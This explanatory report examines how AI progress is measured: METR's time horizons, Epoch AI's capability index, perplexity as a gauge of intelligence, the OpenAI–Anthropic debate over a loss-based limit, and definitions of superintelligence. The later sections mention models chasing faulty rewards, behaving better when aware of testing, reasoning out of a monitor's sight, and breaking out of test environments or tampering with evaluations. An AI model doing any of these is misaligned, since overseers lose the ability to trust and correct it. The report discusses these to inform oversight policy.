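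Better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. Lewis notes that changing the records so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed reduces its 50% horizon by about a quarter, because its curve then drops more steeply and crosses 50% earlier. METR (2026) examined its own modelling choices and found that most reasonable alternatives lower the recent 50% estimates and often raise the 80% ones.

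In principle METR can add longer tasks, as it did in January 2026, when it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set. The new values generally fell within the old ranges (METR, 2026). But timing experts on tasks that take weeks is slow and expensive, and models have improved faster than METR could add tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements again in November 2026 and concluded that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

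### Lewis's argument that the steps are arbitrary

Lewis, writing in August 2026, argues that neither index can show how fast AI is improving. The argument runs as follows.

1. To say that progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down, we need a scale on which equal steps stand for equal gains in capability.
2. On the ECI, the size of the steps comes from the curve that Epoch AI chose. With a steepness of 1, going from 50% to 88% counts as twice the gain of going from 27% to 50%, but only because the curve is logistic. On a straight line it would count as about 1.7 times the gain. The data don't favour either curve, since Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fits as well as the logistic one.
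3. Researchers design new benchmarks to separate the models of the day. If AI were slowing down but each new benchmark covered a narrower band of ability, small gains would still produce large changes in score. The steepness term corrects for this only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. Without that assumption, the scores establish the order of the models and nothing more.
4. The time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. Studies of how long people take over test questions support this, and the time also depends on who is doing the task. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks taken from METR's code.
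5. Time horizons would therefore grow exponentially even if models improved by equal steps. In METR's results, each extra 6% of tasks that a model solves goes with roughly one doubling of its horizon.
6. The straight line on the ECI and the exponential on METR's chart may therefore be one picture with two vertical axes, and nothing shows that either axis is the right one for capability.

Lewis tests whether capability is proportional to time horizon by comparing two successive Claude models, Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (719 minutes). If it were, the 426-minute step between them would be larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that this comparison may be unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend, the estimates are very uncertain at that length, and on the 80% horizon the step was only about 40% as large as everything before it. But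 the same assumption gives equally odd results elsewhere, such as placing o3 roughly midway between GPT-2 and GPT-5.4.

Lewis considers the reply that time may be the right measure of ability and that our intuitions compress it, much as our ears compress loudness. On this view, a child who progresses from times tables to a doctorate becomes many thousands of times better at mathematics, and an AI could be a hundred times better than the average physicist and still be nowhere near discovering general relativity in 1915. The view is coherent, but few people who quote the time horizon as a measure of capability have accepted these implications.

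As Lewis says, the objection to the logistic curve is the weakest. Changing the curve alters the gaps between neighbouring models but leaves the broad shape of the ECI chart much the same. New benchmarks could have a larger effect. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by 0.35 units a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. Lewis points out that many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared in the same period, just as models began to reason step by step. These benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, so the apparent acceleration may partly reflect a change in what the index measures.

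METR's chart bends at a similar point, and Lewis thinks the reason may be similar. The shortest quarter of its tasks are single steps in software work, and most of the rest are longer projects. A project that needs ten steps in a row amplifies small improvements, because a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 35% of such projects and one at 95% finishes 60%. Steady progress could therefore look faster once models moved on to the projects. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since steeper benchmarks would also appear if the statistical model had corrected for them perfectly and AI progress had really sped up.

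### The defence of the two indices

Ho and colleagues concede that one number can't fully describe a model. They chose the simplest version to see whether it would work, and it explains about 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The exceptions mostly reflect specialisation, such as the Claude models' strength in coding.

They also tested whether their results depend on which benchmarks they included. When they dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, estimated growth in capability stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, compared with a main estimate of 0.55. They then compared benchmarks that AI companies had publicly reported scores on, and so might have trained for, with benchmarks without reported scores. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, equal to about two and a half months of progress, but a difference that size could be due to chance. These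 checks address the worry that a few popular benchmarks drive the index, but not Lewis's objection, because nearly all recent benchmarks, reported or not, were written to separate recent models.

The best evidence that the two indices track something real is that they agree, even though METR measured its time horizons separately. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula, e^(3.69C − 4.58), that converts an ECI score C into a time horizon in minutes, and it explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. It predicts about three hours for GPT-5, and METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes. An extra 0.55 units, about a year's gain, multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months. But the ECI matches the *logarithm* of the horizon, as Lewis would expect, and the match can't show which of the two scales has equal steps.

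According to Lewis, Epoch AI claims that equal increases in its index represent equal increases in capability, or at least in impressiveness, although it accepts that other things people care about may not follow the index. One result casts doubt on this claim. In Ho and colleagues' longer series, the index rose by about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1.0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but many people found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that frequent releases after GPT-4 made the later step feel smaller, and that the scores of the oldest models are unreliable because there are so few of them. Either may be true, but if the index is supposed to track impressiveness, it is hard to justify using people's impressions as evidence only when they agree with it.

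METR defends its chart mostly by limiting what it claims. It says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work, because the tasks are clean, have clear success criteria and suit someone new to the project. It uses an exponential trend because that fitted the horizons of models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It has found similar exponential trends outside software, though the horizons differ in length. None of these claims requires equal steps on the chart to be equal steps in capability. A forecaster can extend the trend in hours to estimate when models will manage week-long software tasks. This assumes only that the trend continues and the timings are sound.

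### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed

The disagreement over steps matters most for claims about acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, based mainly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed its researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the result that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8.

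A twofold difference in pace greatly changes forecasts. Under Ho and colleagues' conversion, a 16-hour horizon growing at 0.55 units a year would reach about 120 hours, or three working weeks, after a year. At twice that pace it would reach about 920 hours, or 23 working weeks. The conversion may not hold that far beyond the models it came from, but a company deciding how soon it needs stricter safeguards would plan very differently for the two cases.

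The estimate is sensitive to how the analysis is done. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Zvi notes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the pace hasn't changed, apart from one jump at Mythos.

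The choice of benchmarks had already caused a disagreement in the spring. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes outside estimates that put Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's index, while Anthropic's version showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agent tasks, and that Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end. If so, both indices can be accurate for their own mix of tasks, and Anthropic's models were improving faster at some tasks than at others.

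METR itself raised further doubts, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. AECI covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could speed up further if AI takes over more of the research. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own work, but stressed how uncertain this estimate was. It gave very little weight to an informal poll in which employees thought the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast.

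Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in the post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He wrote that explaining what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

Lewis's argument raises another doubt, which more access couldn't remove. The scores can't show whether a point near the top of the index represents as much capability as a point lower down. If it represents only half as much, a doubling in points per year is no acceleration, and if it represents twice as much, the acceleration is fourfold.

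### Scores and real work

METR worries about easily checked tasks because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can tell whether a result is good, as with a program that must pass its tests. Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that a computer can check, so an index built from them will tend to rise fastest where training is most effective.

The November update of METR's chart included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On checkable tasks, some capabilities continued to grow exponentially.

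Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee. A model can therefore lead the index and still fall short of the standard for an ordinary job, and its index value doesn't show how far short it falls.

OpenAI has published more detailed figures on its own researchers' tasks. Between March and October 2026, the share that agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Results also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

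These figures are enough for a rough version of METR's calculation. In March the odds of success were about 0.30 on the shorter tasks and 0.15 on the longer ones, so they halved when the length doubled. If the typical task is in the middle of its band, a logistic curve through both points crosses 50% success at a task length of about 50 minutes. The same calculation for October gives a little over two hours. That is a doubling about every five months, close to the pace on METR's chart, but both estimates are far below the 16 hours or more that METR found for Mythos in the spring.

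Part of the difference probably comes from whose time is measured. METR times contractors who are new to the project, while OpenAI's estimates are for its own kind of work. If contractors need ten times as long as insiders, as they did on METR's code, a task that takes a contractor 16 hours takes an insider about an hour and a half. The rest may come from how people judge real work. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people assess the whole result instead of running automatic checks, which can pass code that works but that nobody would want to maintain.

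In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between charts and reality is growing, citing the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks, which grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had extrapolated. The two bands are consistent with that. The curve became flatter between March and October, and if we extend it to shorter tasks, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This extrapolates well beyond the tasks OpenAI reported, but the contrast is plausible. Agents can become much more likely to finish long tasks while remaining nearly as unreliable on short ones, and a manager who can't check every result cares more about the reliability.

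An index can also miss changes. Lewis notes that some software engineers stopped writing code by hand around the time of Opus 4.5, but METR's curve stayed on trend. In METR's studies of developers, AI tools went from slowing people down by about 20% to speeding them up by about 20% while the time horizon rose from one hour to five. Lewis considers economic figures, such as what customers will pay for a better model, the least bad measures of progress because they measure something people care about directly.

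Another approach is to measure how much time a better model saves. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to spend eight hours making a training script run faster with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Hours have a true zero and equal steps, so this ratio does not depend on an assumed curve. However, the estimate comes from a pilot with a single task, and a script's running time is among the easiest research results to grade.

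## How well a model predicts text as a measure of intelligence

Log-perplexity doesn't require anyone to choose tasks, or to replace them when models become too good at them, as an index does. It is a language model's average error in predicting the next token of a text that wasn't in its training data, so lower is better. Developers also call it pretraining loss, because pretraining consists of reducing this error on the training text. Late in 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic published loss figures, which AI companies rarely share, and disagreed about whether a limit on AI could be based on them.

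A model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if the model was certain and right, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0.

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss, −ln p | Bits, log₂(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| of | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| France | 1/16 | 2.77 | 4 |
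| is | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Paris | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Average | – | 1.21 | 1.75 |

The log-perplexity is 1.21, so the perplexity is e^1.21, or about 3.4. This means the model's uncertainty was about the same as if it had been choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens each time. A model with less knowledge of geography might give "Paris" a probability of only 1/8, which would raise the log-perplexity to 1.56. A model that gave "Paris" a probability of 1 would get 1.04. More knowledge of geography couldn't lower it further, because nobody can tell from "The capital of" which country the writer has in mind.

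### Good prediction and good compression

The last column shows why a good predictor is also a good compressor. Compressors save space by giving likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes, and the ideal code for a token with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits long. Arithmetic coding comes within a bit or two of this ideal for a whole text. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the part belonging to the token that actually comes next, divides that part in the same way, and so on. After the four tokens in the table, the remaining interval has a width of 1/2 × 1/16 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/128. Identifying a number inside it takes 7 bits, plus one or two. Anyone with the same model can rebuild the text by repeating the divisions and checking where the number falls. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.99 can compress 1,000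 tokens to about 1,430 bits, and one with a log-perplexity of 0.76 can compress them to about 1,100.

One can also use a compressor to predict the next word of a text, by compressing the text with each possible next word added and treating the word that adds the fewest bits as the most likely.

In the 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed a general theory of prediction based on short descriptions of data. His ideal predictor averages the predictions of every program that would have produced the data so far. It gives shorter programs more weight, as in Legg and Hutter's later measure of universal intelligence. If a computer could simulate the source of the data, the predictor's squared errors add up to a finite total, even over an endless sequence. For a source that a 100-bit program describes, the total is less than 70. Nobody can run this predictor, for the same reason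 that nobody can compute universal intelligence exactly.

Many researchers conclude from this that compressing well requires understanding. A table of the planets' positions over a thousand years takes up a lot of space, but a short program can compute it from the law of gravity and the starting positions. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave the example of a detective novel whose last page has the words "the murderer is" followed by a name. A model must have followed the plot to predict that name.

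Marcus Hutter turned the idea into a contest in 2006. The Hutter Prize rewards anyone who sets a new record for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, which since 2020 has been a billion bytes long. The size of the decompression program counts towards the total, because a program that contained the text would otherwise win, much as Block's lookup machine would pass a test of conversation. The rules also limit the program's memory and running time. In 2024 Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll reduced the sample to about 111 million bytes, or 11% of its size. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind had reported in 2023 that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, could reduce the same text to about 8%, but the model takes up over a hundred times as much space as the text. Developers of language models guard against memorized text by testing on text that they kept out of training.

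A better compressor isn't necessarily more intelligent in any sense that people recognise. The programs that won the Hutter Prize, for example, can't hold a conversation. Some of the most demanding predictions also barely affect average loss. If a detective novel has 100,000 tokens and ten suspects, a model that has worked out the murderer saves ln 10, or about 2.3, on the token that names the murderer compared with a model that guesses at random. This lowers the average by 0.000023. Following the plot helps a little with many earlier words too, but so does learning how the author uses commas, and the loss doesn't separate the two gains. Predicting what people write is also different from working out what is true. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* mentions researchers at Google DeepMind who make this point about accuracy. Prediction doesn't require choosing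 actions either, so AIXI adds a planning step to Solomonoff's predictions.

### Pachocki's case

Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, describes modern AI as mostly training a compressor. He argues that one number has tracked the abilities of every generation of OpenAI's models, while benchmarks went in and out of use. His published figures are for a sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training.

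| Log-perplexity | Model | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | A 2026 model | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | None yet | Further abilities that nobody can name in advance |

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's uncertainty about each token was equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the mathematical model's to choosing among about 2.1. That looks like a small change for such a large difference in ability. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for over a year, and Pachocki says solutions came one after another once the company moved to the model at 0.76.

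Pachocki expects something similar in AI research. Deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years, so models might start finding many such insights as soon as 2027, which would speed up pretraining. He thinks research on alignment and monitoring would also benefit, but probably not enough to keep up. He wants a measure that remains informative no matter how much of the research AI does. Counting how many researchers a company has replaced wouldn't show whether its models were getting better.

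The table is good evidence that loss is a durable measure, but weaker evidence that lower loss produced the new abilities, because almost everything about AI models improved over the same years. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* makes this objection and points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI's models improved greatly, mainly through reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning. Pachocki also admits that nobody could have known beforehand which ability would appear at which loss. Readers can look up the tasks behind a benchmark score, but they can't know what a loss of 0.70 means until a model reaches it.

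### How fast the loss is falling

Pachocki's chart shows that pretraining loss has recently begun to fall much faster. Cotra and Denain, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power and to a smaller extent to automation, though he reports that AI has already contributed to the design of the newest models.

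The faster recent pace leaves less time to set a limit before models reach it. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the recent pace, it would take the company about two and a half months to get from there to 0.70 and about four months to get to 0.68. At the earlier pace, getting to 0.70 would take about a year and a half.

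Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks from AI, worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Zvi doubts this but calls it possible, since OpenAI held back only a small amount of data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer on average, a text contains fewer of them but each is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even though the model is no worse. The chart may then understate progress between the two models.

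### The weaknesses that Pachocki names

Pachocki lists four problems with perplexity as a shared measure. One is that it doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Predicting OpenAI's code matters only because models that predict better have tended to be more capable. Another is that some advances, such as step-by-step reasoning, come after pretraining and don't change the loss. Figures are also hard to compare because laboratories test on different texts.

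The remaining problem is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, or floor. Even a perfect predictor couldn't reach 0, because writers make choices that the earlier text doesn't determine, such as the country in the example sentence or the name a programmer gives a variable. Suppose the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60. A model at 0.76 is then 0.16 above it, and improving to 0.68 closes half of that gap. If the floor is 0.30, the same improvement closes only about a sixth. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach the floor, while smaller and smaller improvements in loss represent larger increases in intelligence.

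If he is right, equal steps in loss aren't equal steps in intelligence, and nobody can correct for this without knowing the lowest possible loss. Loss measures compression on a ratio scale, since it has a true zero and halving it halves the size of the compressed text. But it can at most rank models by intelligence, and only models that developers have trained in much the same way after pretraining.

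The choice of text can also distort the results. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because predicting code would be a poor guide to their general abilities, given their training data. General text would allow a longer comparison, but he chose code because OpenAI now relies on it most to judge its progress.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he objected to using it as the basis for a limit. His main evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. A Chinese report by 机器之心 gives the figures, and another, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the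 same figures for the OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

| Model | Loss, on its developer's own test text | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
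| Unreleased Claude model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points in capability, because OpenAI used much more reinforcement learning on the later two. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. If laboratories had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.89, the agreement would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The Claude models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with Opus 5.5 scoring higher than the unreleased August model despite a worse loss.

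In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. Developers who keep their models above a certain loss need an upper bound, because they want assurance that none of those models can do something dangerous. GPT-4o's loss, for example, could not be used to predict what o3 would do.

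Pachocki had already conceded that loss misses advances outside pretraining, so the two agree on the facts. Both use loss as an early warning, and both want to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight. Pachocki also proposed basing limits on "perplexity and other measurements". The two differ on how much a limit should depend on the pretraining stage. Pachocki thinks that surprising new abilities come from pretraining, and that loss lets developers detect the risk before anyone starts reinforcement learning or knows what to test for. A capability index can only be calculated once the model is finished.

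Kaplan still considers loss a far better guide than training computation, which current laws rely on. 机器之心 reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds for frontier models at 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer, because better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability. Since June, Anthropic has asked legislators to lower the threshold to 10^25.

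### What developers would do under a limit

Kaplan's other objections concern how developers would respond to a limit, and they draw on Goodhart's law. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put the law this way: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart formulated the original version in 1975 about British monetary policy. Growth in the money supply had been a useful guide to the economy, but it became unreliable once the authorities tried to control the economy through it.

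A limit on loss would give developers a reason to make their models look worse, whereas gaming a benchmark usually means making a model look better. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways to raise the measured loss. Developers could change how quickly the training steps shrink near the end of pretraining, add other training goals, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. They could also replace next-token prediction with a method such as text diffusion, which generates a passage by gradually cleaning up noise. None of these changes has to hurt the model's performance after reinforcement learning, and some might happen without any intention to cheat.

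Kaplan also argues that a worse loss costs a developer almost nothing, because customers don't pay for loss. To lower a capability score, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors could catch the lie more easily. This argument is persuasive for models on sale but less so for the unreleased models that companies use in their own research, because no customer would notice if a carelessly set up test gave such a model a low score. Those are also the models most likely to speed up AI research. To address this, Kaplan proposes giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's so that they can test unreleased models themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this.

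A limit on pretraining alone might also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. They could take a smaller, cheaper pretrained model and train it much more afterwards, or even move some next-token prediction into the later stage, where it wouldn't count toward the limit. Lorica, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), reports another of Kaplan's worries, that laboratories held at a limit could use the time to find better ways of training.

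Kaplan considers heavy reinforcement learning the more dangerous path. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a mistake in the reward rules of even one can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing the task. 机器之心 adds that some of the company's recent alignment incidents involved faulty environments. Kaplan also compares four models that went through the same later training, using an automated audit where lower scores mean less misbehaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. He takes these scores as preliminary evidence that alignment training generalises better when the pretrained model is stronger.

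The evidence is thin because it covers only four models from one company. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so its good score may partly reflect better behaviour under observation. OpenAI worries that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. According to IT之家, he answers that developers can also strengthen the separate models that watch for particular misbehaviour, such as breaking out of a test environment or tampering with an evaluation.

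More pretraining may make a model easier to align but harder to read, while heavier reinforcement learning may teach it bad behaviour without changing its loss. The published figures don't show which effect is larger. Each company's proposal is stronger against the danger it emphasises and relies most on a measure the company already uses internally.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index such as the ECI, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and a record of how much AI speeds up research and how involved people remain in it. He also supports a waiting period between finishing a new frontier model and using it for AI research. Equal gains on the index may not reflect equal gains in capability, and developers train on tasks like those it contains. A threshold only requires ranking models in the right order, though, and the index matches the abilities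 of the models in the table more closely than loss does.

### Comparing laboratories

Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so the losses in the table can't be used to compare Claude models with GPT models. Every Claude model in the table has a much lower loss than any GPT model, including Claude 1, from March 2023, whose loss of 0.313 is less than half that of GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal notes that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

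Anthropic's progress has also accelerated less than OpenAI's. Its loss fell from 0.313 to 0.250 between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model, it fell about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast, but part of that speedup arises because an unreleased model appears on the chart before it would reach customers. OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration is already visible in its released models. 机器之心 adds that METR found no acceleration of that size in the ECI. Loss and the ECI therefore give different estimates of how much OpenAI's progress has sped up.

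In a post that Zvi reproduces, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, reported that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, about the same as the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models can be compared directly because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the test set and report the results. Suleyman calls this access a special case.

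He suggests that other laboratories report bits per byte, the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text. Suppose a line of code is 12 bytes long. One model's tokenizer splits it into three tokens, with a loss of 1.0 on each, and another's splits it into two tokens, with a loss of 1.5 on each. The first model looks much better by loss per token, but both have a total loss of 3.0 nats, which is about 4.3 bits, or 0.36 bits per byte, so they predicted the line equally well.

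This solves the problem of different tokens but not of different texts. A shared test would need text that no laboratory had trained on and that didn't favour any one laboratory's models. OpenAI's code is a poor candidate, since a model that has learned the company's programming habits will predict it more easily. A neutral organisation could collect new text and run every model on it, but once it published the text, the next models might train on it. Each laboratory could still commit to a limit on its own scale, as long as outsiders could check that it hadn't changed the text or the method.

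### Limiting how far AI may exceed people

Eight days after Pachocki's post, Altman and Brockman made two proposals in a statement from OpenAI. The first is to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, even if developers can align it perfectly, because people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. The second is to require developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations.

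A threshold on loss could serve, at least roughly, as a tripwire for the second proposal. It requires only that models with lower loss tend to be more capable, which has held when their later training was similar. Kaplan's figures show that the loss threshold also needs a capability threshold beside it. An agreement could count a model as over the limit if it crosses either one. The capability threshold could then catch o3, and the loss threshold could catch a strong pretrained model before anyone had drawn out its abilities.

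The first proposal requires a distance between AI and people, which loss doesn't provide. An IQ score places someone within a human population, but we don't measure people's intelligence by their log-perplexity on OpenAI's code. To measure how well people predict text, Claude Shannon had them guess a passage letter by letter in a 1951 experiment, and estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per letter. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research compared people with language models at predicting the next token, and found people consistently worse than even fairly small models such as the Ada version of GPT-3. By this measure, AI overtook people years ago, with a model that could hardly have done anyone's job. Every model on Pachocki's chart would count as superhuman, including GPT-3.5, from 2022.

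The loss at which models first match experts in some field would be an unstable reference point, because reinforcement learning changes what a model can do at a given loss. o3 was much closer to human experts than GPT-4o was, although the two had almost the same loss. The reference point would also differ between fields, and it wouldn't show whether a further drop of 0.05 takes a model slightly past the experts or far beyond them.

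Altman and Brockman want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow and check what a model is doing. This avoids part of the difficulty, because it doesn't require measuring how many times smarter than people a machine is. Testers can try to assess monitorability by having a model try to evade its monitors, as Kaplan also proposes. Pachocki gives an example of such a milestone, a successor to the monitors that now read models' written reasoning. He hasn't said where the first limit should be or when it should take effect, PYMNTS reports.

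Without an agreed numerical limit, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Altman and Brockman say they made such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards. Publishing loss curves helps laboratories judge this even if nobody sets a limit, because rivals can see when a curve turns downwards.

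## Measuring intelligence above the human level

OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI may exceed people assumes that someone can measure the gap. Tests that people write and mark measure it poorly, because a system with a perfect score could be slightly or vastly better than its examiners. Definitions of superintelligence also set very different thresholds, some much easier to test for than others.

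### Where the definitions put the mark

The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must far surpass the best person at every intellectual activity, including the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels. Falling short in one activity disqualifies it, so if counting the objects in a picture is an intellectual activity, GPT-6 Astra fails however many theorems it proves. A tester would need a complete list of such activities and would have to decide what "far" means for each.

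In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so it could still have an occasional weakness. He described three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

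David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) defines a superintelligence as a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. To apply this definition, a tester has to compare the two gaps, but hardly any test suits both mice and the most intelligent people.

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with a large organisation. A superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, on virtually every task and in a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could spend the ten years building a superintelligence and give it the problem. AGI is roughly as capable as the median person, and a system at expert level in everything falls between AGI and superintelligence. All three lie on a continuum that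 ends in AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. Genewein and colleagues give no score for AGI or superintelligence, and they concede that a direct test against such an organisation would be completely impractical.

Genewein and colleagues also mention a definition that doesn't specify a number of people. A system would be superintelligent if it did virtually as well alone as with the help of a large group of people. Chess engines seem to have reached this point. For some years after Deep Blue, a strong player working with an engine could beat the engine alone, but today's engines gain almost nothing from human help. Genewein and colleagues prefer their main definition, partly because this one could be much harder to meet.

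### A faster mind, a million copies and a deeper mind

Three imaginary systems illustrate the differences: a human-level mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a person, a million copies of a human-level mind working together, and a system with insights that no number of people would reach.

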